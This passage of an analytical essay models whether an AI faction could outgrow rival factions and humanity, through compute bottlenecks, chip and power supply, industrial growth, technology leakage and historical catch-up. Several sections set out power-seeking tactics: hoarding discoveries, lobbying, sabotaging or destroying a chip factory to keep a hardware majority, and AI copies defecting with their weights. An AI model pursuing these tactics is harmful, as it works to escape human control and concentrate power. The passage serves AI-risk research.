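Sytsma presents his results as the direction and strength of economic pressures, not as forecasts. He holds the coefficients constant throughout each run, although he expects real ones to change. For instance, β might rise as more capable systems learn more from each task. The equations also treat chips, factories and electricity as one kind of hardware, so they cannot show whether a leader with plenty of one would be short of another.

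### Factions without a national income

If the owner of an AI faction keeps everything the faction's copies earn, the faction's μ is zero, and the condition for growth through reinvestment becomes 0 > λx × λh. This condition cannot be met while leads in technology and hardware both shrink over time.

The faction might still grow if its developer used the revenue from a popular model to buy more chips and run more copies of it, even without meaning to strengthen any faction. But the developer could also use the money to train a replacement with different goals. Deployment would then have helped the developer pull away from its competitors, but the faction would have stopped growing.

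Perfect substitution is a more reasonable assumption inside an AI faction than in a national economy, because nearly all of the faction's workers are AI systems. Its copies might also learn faster from deployment, because the faction could build what one copy learnt into the next version of every copy. These differences would make β larger and deployment more valuable. But human labour would still limit the faction if it relied on people to build power stations or repair machines.

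Income is also a less reliable measure of power for a faction than for a country. Sytsma warns that his model tracks income, not military or political strength. A rich faction might keep its money in a bank that could freeze the account. If A and B rented chips from the same company, that company could move hardware from one to the other within hours. The hardware gap would then depend on whom the company trusted or feared, and A's higher income would help only if A could use it to influence the company's decision.

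## Do shortages of chips, power and machinery hold the leader back?

An AI faction needs chips, memory, electricity and machinery, most of which other people produce. A shortage of any of these could keep a leader close to its rivals if the leader cannot get more of it than they can.

Suppose a faction's research output depends on its research labour and on its computing power for experiments:

output = 1/(0.5/*labour* + 0.5/*computing*)

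Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If labour rises to 100 and computing stays at 1, output rises only to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. A rival with 10 units of labour and the same computing has an output of 1.82, so a tenfold lead in labour gives the leader only a 9 per cent lead in output. But if the leader's computing also rises to 4, its output is 7.7. The shortage therefore keeps factions level only while they have equal access to the scarce input. Once they all have plenty of labour, the ratio of their outputs is close to the ratio of their computing power.

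Output here is the pace of research, so a leader can still gain ground under this cap. Suppose two factions each have 1 unit of labour and 1 unit of computing. One raises its labour to 100 units, and the other does the same a year later. During that year, the leader makes 1.98 years' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes one. After that, both move at the faster pace, and the rival stays about six months behind. If output had risen in proportion to labour, the leader would have gained a lead of 99 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

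AI researchers also run on chips. If the leader moved half its computing from experiments to running the AI researchers, its output in this example would be 0.995, slightly less than before it automated anything.

### Does computing power limit AI research?

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, is 0.5. Nobody knows the real value, and it makes an enormous difference once labour is very plentiful:

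| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Estimates from the wider economy imply upper limits between about 2 and 100. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gave reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research. The economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. He found a limit below ten implausible because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early.

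Davidson concluded that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of compute would barely slow the early stages of a software feedback loop. But he put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

A reader of the essay pointed out that the computing available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, far faster than the number of researchers. If σ were low, labour would have become the bottleneck and more chips would have been nearly useless, yet companies kept buying them. Davidson thought this was a good objection to the simple formula, but a weaker one to a version that replaces computing with the number of "near-frontier" experiments, which use, say, 1 per cent as much computing as the largest training run. Such experiments need more computing as frontier models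 grow, so a company can own far more chips than before and still be unable to run more near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for both versions. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how each company's ratio of research computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. When they counted raw computing, σ was 2.58, meaning labour can easily replace computing. When they counted near-frontier experiments, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

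The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing whichever price is used. With a falling price, that growing share suggests that computing can replace other inputs, but with a rising price, it suggests that other inputs cannot replace computing.

Neither figure is reliable. The data cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing went to research. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, even though the second estimate depends on that number. Another way of calculating chip prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Below one, labour cannot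 replace computing without limit, but with equal weights on the two inputs the limit would still be a roughly 300-fold speed-up.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. They also cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, unless the two sources define research differently.

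Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. They think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments. Davidson adds that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the supply of computing, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving.

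AI systems may also learn to get more from each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 AI models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight research problems, with 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The same AI coder ran all the experiments, so only the quality of the designs differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best human on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). If a leader's designs made its computing go 2.3 times as far, its output in the opening example would rise from 1.98 to 4.5.

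That advantage may be growing quickly. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months, though their final scores have improved much more slowly. The problems were small and gave quick feedback, so the result may not hold for experiments that need thousands of chips. A rival with equally good models would get the same saving.

Less capable research agents may gain nothing from extra chips. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers moved an AI agent to much faster hardware and found no consistent improvement. The agent's average score from automated reviewers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers blamed its poor experiment design. A chip shortage would hold back a faction with such agents only after the agents had become better at choosing what to test.

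### Who controls the chips and the electricity?

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. Forethought points out that no country could take over every step without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what ASML already knows.

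This supply is slow to expand. Chan and colleagues note that developers can use a better AI model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A faction in a software feedback loop might therefore finish several rounds of improvement before one new chip factory opened.

Existing factories are still adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the chips in use at the end of a year are less than a year old, so access to new chips soon matters more than ownership of old ones. If A, B and C each have a third of the stock and A buys 60 per cent of the next year's new chips, A ends the year with 52 per cent, more than B and C combined. If suppliers refuse to sell to A that year, its share falls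 to 10 per cent. If the stock grew by only 20 per cent a year, A would end up with 38 per cent after buying 60 per cent of the new chips, or 28 per cent after buying none.

AI developers already have unequal access to computing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own data centres on a scale that few others can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies in this group. An AI faction inside a developer would have even less direct access to the hardware than the developer itself.

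Electricity supply may be harder to expand than chip production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) simulated an investment boom after AI becomes able to do human work, and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If AI chips used 1 per cent of all electricity and their consumption rose 3.3-fold a year, they would need the entire supply in just under four years. Doubling the supply over four years would delay that by only about eight months.

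More efficient chips would delay a power shortage, and AI companies could outbid other users for power. But a faction that had bought most of the chips might not have the power to run them, while a rival with fewer chips and its own power stations kept growing.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

A faction could ease these shortages by building more chip factories, power plants and machinery, but it would need workers to do so. If robots could do the physical work, they could build more robots and factories, and the supply of human workers would no longer limit production. Writers on AI call the resulting surge in physical production an industrial explosion.

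Binder estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, using American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If machines did all the work and the economy put as much as possible into expansion, physical output could double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

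The robots would add little to the cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. The main delay would come at the start. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them, so total production would take several years to double the first time. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would also grow more slowly, doubling in closer to two years than one.

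These figures assume 2017 production methods and no new technology, so an economy run by advanced AI might grow faster, but some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to that one. An AI faction without human allies could not rely on this, since the freed workers might refuse to help it or might work for a rival.

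Because growth of this kind gives constant returns, a two-year head start with yearly doublings would make the leader four times as large as its rival, and that ratio would not grow. Binder's rate is also for an economy that has every industry it needs in the right proportions. A faction that owned robot factories but no mines or steelworks would have to trade for what it lacked, and it could grow only as fast as its suppliers.

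### One company against the world

In an appendix to Forethought's analysis of countries, Davidson considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first have to become the only supplier of frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use that temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI computing power. Its better demonstrations would attract more investment, and its better algorithms would let it get more out of each chip.

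The company would then have months or perhaps years to turn its lead in cognitive work into physical capital before a competitor caught up. It could not simply buy enough, because the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion and even $1 trillion a year would be far too little. Davidson therefore assumed, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine more months to multiply it. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

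| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson initially thought the company would probably fail because he expected physical capital to double about once a year when AI first matched human abilities. Even the last column is optimistic, since it assumes the rest of the world does not grow. The company would also have to fend off a government with strong security reasons to intervene. Davidson later decided he should have considered the more advanced AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion. Such AI might design machines that multiply much faster, so he now finds the company's success more plausible.

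Much of the company's difficulty comes from starting with a four-hundredth of the world's capital. A starts with a third, so if B and C didn't grow, A would need to double only once to match them combined, which would take a year at Davidson's rate. But B and C could build robots too, so A would also need to double faster than they do.

### Would rival factions depend on the same suppliers?

Factions that began on ordinary data centres would probably all need the same chip factories, memory makers and power grids, which would give the operators some influence over the leader, A. An irreplaceable supplier could cut A off on its own. If the total stock of chips kept growing at its current rate, A would lose most of its share in a year without new chips. The threat would weaken if the stock grew more slowly or A learnt to make its own chips.

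Suppliers might prefer to sell to the leader, however. In the opening example, doubling the computing of a leader with 100 units of labour raises its output by 1.94. The same chips raise the output of a rival with 1 unit of labour by only 0.33. If both value output equally, the leader can afford to pay nearly six times as much for the chips. In an open market, most of the scarce chips would then go to the faction already ahead. Sytsma found for RAND that scarce hardware can protect a leader, and this is one way it can do so.

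High bids would also give much of the leader's gain to its suppliers. A supplier that feared having only one customer might reserve some chips for B and C. Once B and C had automated their own research, they would value the chips as highly as A did, and would then need money or investors more than better technology.

Owners of other physical resources could bargain in a similar way. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that direct German workers to build robots in existing German factories. If only one AI company sold this service, it could keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the German factory owners might keep most of it. Competition between A, B and C would likewise leave more of the gains with factory owners, unless A used its profits to buy the factories.

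A could also try to control a bottleneck through lobbying or sabotage, both of which Davidson mentions as ways for a company to protect a lead. Capturing a chip factory might gain it little, because the factory would still need equipment and materials from other countries. Destroying the factory would be easier, and could help A if it already owned most of the chips. If A had 52 per cent of the stock and no one could get new chips, it would keep its majority until the existing ones wore out.

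## How much leakage does it take to stop a lead from growing?

If A owns most of the chips, B and C cannot use them, but they may still learn what A knows. The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that a follower improves faster the further it is behind the best available technology. This is a simple model of how one AI faction catches up with another.

Let *R* be the capability gap, the leader's capability divided by the follower's. The leader grows at a rate *g*, and the follower grows at a rate

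*b* + *c* × (*R* − 1)

Here *b* is the growth that comes from the follower's own research, and *c* is the leakage rate, the share of the gap that the follower closes per year by copying, theft, imitation or purchase. The gap stops changing when both factions grow equally fast, which happens at

*R* = 1 + (*g* − *b*)/*c*

If the gap is wider than this, copying makes the follower grow faster than the leader and the gap narrows. If it is smaller, the leader grows faster and the gap widens.

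Suppose *g* is 1 a year, so the leader doubles about every eight months. If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the gap settles at 1.5.

| | *g* | *b* | *c* | Gap settles at | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 × | 4.9 months |
| Tenfold growth, same leakage | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 × | 2.2 months |
| Tenfold growth, tenfold leakage | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.5 × | 0.5 months |

If research speeds up tenfold and copying does not, the gap widens from 1.5 to 6, and it passes 5 in less than six months. If copying speeds up as much as research, the gap stays at 1.5. Whether a leakage rate is high or low therefore depends on the speed of progress. The lead in calendar time shrinks in both cases, even though the gap quadruples in the first.

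If growth rates are steady, any leakage eventually stops a lead from growing, though the lead may be overwhelming by then. With a leakage rate of 0.01, the gap in the starting case would settle at 51.

For three factions that start as equals, the critical gap is 2, because A then matches B and C combined. Leakage keeps A below that level if *c* is larger than *g* − *b*, A's advantage in growth. When A doubled every 10 months and the others every 11, its advantage was only 0.076 a year, so B and C could have kept it below the critical gap by closing about 8 per cent of the gap each year. Had they doubled every 20 months, they would have needed to close about 42 per cent. Rivals can therefore easily prevent slow outgrowing, like that in the opening example, unless A keeps its discoveries almost completely secret.

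### When growth keeps speeding up

The gap settles only if growth rates are steady, and increasing returns make them rise. In the growth law with exponent *e*, a leader slightly larger than its rival grows faster by about *e* × *b* × (*R* − 1), where *b* is again the follower's own growth rate. Copying adds *c* × (*R* − 1) to the follower's growth. The lead therefore widens if

*e* × *b* > *c*

If *e* is a quarter, a small lead starts to widen once the follower's own growth rate is more than four times the leakage rate. If *e* is 1, the lead widens as soon as that growth rate exceeds the leakage rate, however large the gap is. If growth keeps accelerating, any fixed leakage rate eventually becomes too low to stop the lead from growing.

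The failure can come late and without much warning. In the 60 to 40 example with *e* at 1, the leader started by growing at 6 per cent a year. Suppose that the follower also closes 10 per cent of the gap each year:

| Year | Leader compared with follower, no leakage | With 10% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × | 1.5 × |
| 9 | 2.1 × | 1.3 × |
| 14 | 4.1 × | 1.5 × |
| 16.5 | 51 × | 5.5 × |

For nine years an observer would see the follower catching up. The trend then reverses, although nobody has become more secretive.

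On Gan's capability index, which runs from 0 to 1, the gap between leader and follower settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own speed, divided by the leakage rate. At the leader's starting speed, that is about 0.1. By the end of the 18-month takeoff, the leader moves about 28 times as fast, and the gap would settle far above the index's maximum of 1.

Gan infers an illustrative leakage rate of 10.6 per cent a month from other people's estimates. If the same rate applied to software quality, it would keep a small gap from growing in the fully automated loop that Chan and colleagues modelled until software was doubling every two and a half months, a pace the loop would take between nine and ten months to reach. But the rate is very uncertain. If a follower would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped improving, copying could supply from 58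 per cent of the follower's progress, if the lag is eight months, to 94 per cent, if it is four.

Leakage can permanently contain a leader whose growth is accelerating only if leakage also accelerates, so that it stays at least *e* times the growth rate. Writers on AI have disagreed for years about whether leakage would keep up.

### One project or a shared economy of ideas?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, written mainly in late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether improvements would spread between AI projects at all. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself until it was far beyond everyone else. Hanson expected improvements to spread through a wider economy that would advance together.

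Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals video conferencing, hypertext and the first computer mouse they had ever seen. But the team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributed this to tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

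He also thought that information had come to leak more easily over time. The first farmers and industrialists gained a smaller advantage over their contemporaries than early humans gained over other apes, and he attributed this mainly to easier copying, helped by shared standards. He would expect one AI project to outgrow the rest of the world only if the barriers to sharing information were closer to those between humans and chimpanzees.

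Yudkowsky thought the barriers between AI systems might be that high. Two AIs with different designs would each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, and neither could simply pass its knowledge to the other. In 2008, programmers could buy data for a new AI but not ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to transfer, so each AI would mostly keep to itself the gains from its own work and the further gains built on them.

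He allowed that some general algorithms would be worth selling. But he thought that an AI able to understand and install another's algorithms could already do AI research, so rapid self-improvement would have begun before such a trade did. He also conceded that translation was less likely to be an obstacle for superintelligent systems in the long run.

Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always begin with many incompatible designs and then converge. Visionaries build systems that share nothing, while commercial developers try hard to match standards. Groups that share standards accumulate improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them.

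AI development has since come closer to Hanson's expectation on this point. Most language models use variants of one design. Developers can also download some finished models and adapt them, which is much like the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. A follower can even train on another model's written answers without understanding how that model represents an apple internally. Even with a shared design, though, some later discoveries may not spread, because a developer can still keep a training method secret.

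Hanson's argument also relies on motives that rival factions may lack. Companies adopt standards because customers and partners reward them for it. A faction trying to outgrow its rivals might prefer a design those rivals cannot use. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI projects with different values are less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson suggested that developers who feared falling behind could own shares in one another or agree to exchange information. Factions with different goals could make the same agreements if they could enforce them.

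Even perfect sharing between AI systems would not help humans keep up, because human brains cannot install an AI's improvements. Yudkowsky compared humans to a country that can adopt none of the new technologies. If A, B and C copied everything from one another, they could stay evenly matched while all three outgrew the people who hoped to benefit from their rivalry.

### Do leaks speed up when research does?

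In Forethought's analysis of countries, Davidson was most uncertain about how much technology would spread, but he tentatively expected it to spread a great deal. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thought the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model they can buy access to. They can take apart chips and robots too, and Davidson thought it unrealistic to keep every one out of their hands.

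His other reason was that most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside whichever country leads in AI. The leader's companies would earn most by putting their AI to work in foreign factories. Those factories would then build many of the first advanced robots, which would build more robots in the same places. By this argument, the technology would spread through production abroad, even if nobody stole it.

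Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, rivals would still need about as long as before to buy a new product, work out how it was made and set up production, and by then the product would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would hold the important secrets and nobody could plant a human spy among the AIs. He thought the leader could stop its AIs from leaking much more easily than it could stop the people in a whole industry, and that a faction with more advanced AI would be harder to hack.

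Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but doubted that they had ever spread much technology compared with selling and publishing. He also saw no reason why inventing should speed up more than copying, since a copier starts with clues and can also use AI. Kokotajlo had been picturing different rivals from Davidson's, namely humans trying to copy a superintelligence. He accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the followers had equally good AI.

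In the model, the gap depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the follower's research and copying. Suppose the leader in the starting case becomes a hundred times as fast. If the follower's research and copying stay at the old pace, the gap settles at about 100. If the follower has weaker AI that speeds up both tenfold, the gap settles at 10.5. If both sides have equally good AI, it stays at 1.5.

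Factions of AI systems would not be limited to human speed, so Kokotajlo's first argument applies less to them than to countries without advanced AI. But a faction a few months behind might still be much slower than the leader. In a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, the leader had a hundredfold speed-up while a project six months behind had not yet reached the level of the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, roughly equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much better. He accepted that copying might be too slow with a gap that large.

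He expected the follower to catch up in software once the leader's software progress slowed. If factories then needed several more years to multiply, the follower would still have time to copy the new machines. Kokotajlo expected the growth in software and industry to overlap, which would leave the follower much less time. Neither had direct evidence, because nobody has observed research at close to these speeds.

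They did agree that the leader would sell a lot. Kokotajlo expected it to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best. Holding back the best AI could matter more than preventing leaks. Suppose followers can copy only what the leader has released, and it releases everything six months late. In the starting case, the gap settles at about 2.5 instead of 1.5. If growth and leakage are both ten times as fast, it settles at about 220, because the leader's capability grows 148-fold during the delay. To keep the gap at 2.5, the leader would have to release its discoveries within about 18 days.

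### What hoarding costs

A leader that refuses to sell loses revenue it could have spent on growth. Davidson thought an American ban on selling AI services abroad would massively cut AI companies' revenue and might hand the business to Chinese competitors. Christiano had made a similar point about projects that hoard their technology.

The model gives a rough limit on how much hoarding is worth. Suppose it lowers the leader's growth rate by *h* and reduces the leakage rate from *c* to *c*′. The gap then settles at a higher level only if

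*h*/(*g* − *b*) < 1 − *c*′/*c*

Hoarding therefore helps the leader only if it cuts the leader's growth advantage by a smaller share than it cuts leakage. In the starting case, the growth advantage is 0.5 a year. If hoarding would halve leakage, it helps as long as it lowers the leader's growth rate by less than 0.25, or a quarter of that rate.

A faction that grows only slightly faster than its rivals has much less to gain from reducing leakage. When A doubles every 10 months and the others every 11, halving leakage is worth a reduction of at most 0.038 a year in A's growth rate, which is less than 5 per cent of that rate. If sales add more than that to A's growth rate, A strengthens its position by selling, even though its rivals learn from its products. Hoarding therefore suits a faction that already has a large advantage in growth, or one that depends little on outside customers.

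Sales also affect the rivals' growth. If B and C rely on A's products, hoarding those products slows B and C down too, so A loses less relative to them. If B takes over the customers A turns away, A loses more. A single payment or a short interruption also harms A much less than permanently slower growth. Forethought suggests that a country might accept some lost output in exchange for lasting dominance, because an economy that doubled every year or every week would soon make up the loss.

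Forethought thinks that a serious effort to stop technology from spreading would need unusual coordination, because a country's companies compete to sell abroad. A small group might achieve that coordination by using obedient AI systems to seize power, or the United States and its allies might jointly restrict what authoritarian countries can buy. An AI faction with a common goal could refuse profitable sales more easily, but only if it controlled those sales. A developer that owned the faction's computers might sell access to them regardless of what the faction wanted.

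A leader might also find a way to sell its products without helping customers copy them. Forethought asks whether companies could instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy new technology. Davidson later thought that a single project making all the discoveries would have a strong incentive to do this. A project that rented out its AI and let customers own their inventions would have less reason to, because it would earn money from copiers as well as inventors. An AI faction that did its own research would be more like the project making all the discoveries. Rivals could still reverse-engineer its products, but only with other AI.

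### What could one AI faction copy from another?

The leakage rate represents copying as a steady flow, but a rival could copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt, all at once. If B obtained A's weights every six months, and A's software otherwise grew faster by 0.5 a year, the software gap would never exceed a factor of 1.3. If A's growth advantage were 5 a year, the gap would reach a factor of 12 just before each copy. To keep the gap small as progress sped up, B would have to steal the weights more often.

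If A's systems pursue A's goal, a stolen copy of their weights may keep pursuing it on B's chips, which is not a risk with copied machinery. B would have to change the copy's goal or watch it closely, and might not know whether it had succeeded. Stolen weights are therefore worth less to a rival faction than to a human company that did not know or care about A's goal.

Training on A's outputs might let B acquire A's skills with less of this risk, although some of A's preferences could come with them. B could learn only from outputs it could see. If A gave outsiders access only to an older model, B could approach that model's abilities but would need its own research to go further.

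Common ancestry could make leakage much faster. Yudkowsky made an exception to his argument for AIs of the same "code-clade", meaning systems descended from the same code and deliberately designed to exchange what they learn. He thought the exchange would still take a fair amount of work, because two AIs running identical code can learn different concepts. Factions that split from an already trained model would start with more in common, since their AIs would have learnt most of their concepts before the split. Leakage between them would probably be highest just after the split and fall as each faction retrained its systems. The leader might gain by changing its design early, even if that made its systems somewhat less efficient.

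Factions could also lose secrets through defection. Kokotajlo expects that a leader could easily stop its AIs from leaking, but this assumes that they are loyal or that the leader can monitor them. An AI with access to its own weights could hand over everything it had learnt, whereas a human defector takes only what he can remember or carry. Copies of the same AI are also likely to respond to an offer in the same way, so if one would defect to B in exchange for a promise about the future, many others might too. Leakage through defection could therefore be close to zero for a long time and then suddenly become very large.

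### What must a follower build for itself?

Leakage can close a gap in software but not in hardware, because a follower that copies the design for a chip factory still has to build the factory.

Some knowledge is also nearly as hard to copy as machinery. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson noted that the leading chip companies keep important data on machines without an internet connection and some of their expertise only in people's heads. He thought even a far more advanced AI project might lose months trying to do without these companies. Kokotajlo expected such a project to hire away their staff or buy from their suppliers. The chip companies can slow a leader as well as its followers, and a follower that won their cooperation could make up some lost time.

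Copied designs also cannot make up for a head start in construction. If B received all of A's designs after A had built twice as much machinery as B, both could then expand at the same rate, assuming constant returns. Leakage would stop A's lead from growing beyond two to one, but would not reduce it.

When software spreads quickly, the division of hardware largely decides which faction is strongest. If A held 52 per cent of the chips and all three factions ran identical software, B and C would have nothing left to copy. They could outweigh A only by acquiring more chips or making better use of the ones they had.

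## Did leads grow or shrink when countries industrialised?

The first countries to industrialise pulled away from most of the world for well over a century, while a smaller group caught up with them. The countries that were behind have tried to copy the leaders, but some have had more freedom to do so than others.

Forethought estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson uses that figure to project an American share of about 70 per cent after AI. The size of the rise depends on the starting date. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced roughly 3 per cent of world output in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, only a threefold rise. Even in 1870, Britain produced far less than the rest of the world combined.

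Income per person diverged much further. In 1776, according to Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*, income per person in the richest country, probably the Netherlands, was about four times that in the poorest. In *Divergence, Big Time*, Pritchett (1997) estimated how the gap had changed since 1870. Few poor countries have reliable figures for that year, so he worked out the lowest income per person a country could have had.

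He estimated that a population needs at least $250 per person a year to survive, in 1985 dollars adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. The lowest five-year average on record was $275, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s. At $250, people would have eaten about 1,600 calories a day, a level that countries have rarely fallen to outside famines and wars. About 765 children in 1,000 would have died before the age of five, and a population cannot sustain itself if more than about 600 do.

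| Ratio of incomes per person | 1870 | 1960 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to the poorest country | 8.7 | 38.5 | 45.2 |
| Average of 17 rich countries to the average of all others | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

If the poorest country of 1870 had more than $250 per person, the gap was smaller then and has grown by more since. But the table starts with American income in 1870, when Australia was richer. With Australia as the leader, the 1870 ratio would be about 13, and it would have grown by a factor of 3.5 by 1990 instead of 5. With either leader, the gap doubled about every 50 to 65 years.

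The United States pulled further ahead of poor countries because most of them grew more slowly or started later, not because its own growth kept speeding up. Pritchett extended the American trend of 1870 to 1929 by another 65 years and missed actual income per person in 1994 by only 10 per cent. The pattern is closer to a constant difference in growth rates than to increasing returns.

### Who caught up?

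Among today's rich countries, leads shrank. Of the 17 countries in Pritchett's group, the five richest in 1870 grew the slowest over the next 90 years. A country one standard deviation above the group's average was about 50 per cent richer than average in 1870, but only 12 per cent richer in 1994.

The convergence in incomes among today's rich countries is partly a result of how economists chose the group. Bradford De Long pointed out in 1988 that a list of today's rich countries includes Japan, which was poor and caught up, but leaves out Argentina, which was fairly rich and fell behind. Such a list will almost always show convergence.

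Several large economies did catch up, though at very different times:

| Growth in income per person, % a year | 1870–1960 | 1960 to about 1980 | 1980–1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| United States | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 1.9 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| South Korea | 0.7 (from 1900) | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| China | 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

The United States started with three quarters of British income per person and overtook Britain by growing only 0.6 percentage points a year faster. Germany had almost drawn level with Britain by 1960. Japan's growth rates imply that its income rose from 30 per cent of the American level in 1870 to only 35 per cent in 1960, then reached 72 per cent by 1980. At the growth rates of 1980 to 1994, China was halving its income gap with the United States about every 15 years.

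### Why did only some followers catch up?

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the potential for this kind of growth the advantage of backwardness. A latecomer can adopt machines and methods that others spent decades developing, and can build modern factories without passing through each earlier stage. A country that is further behind has more to copy. Gerschenkron also argued that latecomers often needed substitutes for what the pioneers had built up slowly. In Germany, large banks raised money for heavy industry, and in Russia the state did.

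Starting out poor did not ensure fast growth. Of the 60 countries with incomes below $1,000 per person in 1960, a quarter became poorer over the next three decades. Among 108 developing countries, Pritchett counted 11 that grew by more than 4.2 per cent a year between 1960 and 1990, and 16 whose incomes fell.

Some followers also started to catch up and then stopped. Dowrick and DeLong note that between the world wars, the Soviet Union, colonial Ghana and Argentina all showed signs of catching up. They conclude that convergence has been limited to certain places and periods.

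Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that a follower also needs what he called social capability. This includes an educated workforce, experience running large organisations, and political and financial institutions that let new businesses grow. He expected the fastest catch-up in countries that were technologically backward but socially advanced. Germany and Japan after 1945 fit this description well, since they had lost factories and fallen behind in technology but still had their engineers and managers. In the catch-up formula, social capability would raise *c*, the share of the gap that a follower closes each year.

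The idea is hard to test because, as Abramovitz admitted, nobody knew quite how to measure social capability. It is easy to say after the fact that South Korea had it and another country did not. But the record rules out the same leakage rate for every follower.

### Technologies arrive sooner, but use differs more

Income depends on more than technology, so some economists have measured the spread of inventions directly. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster.

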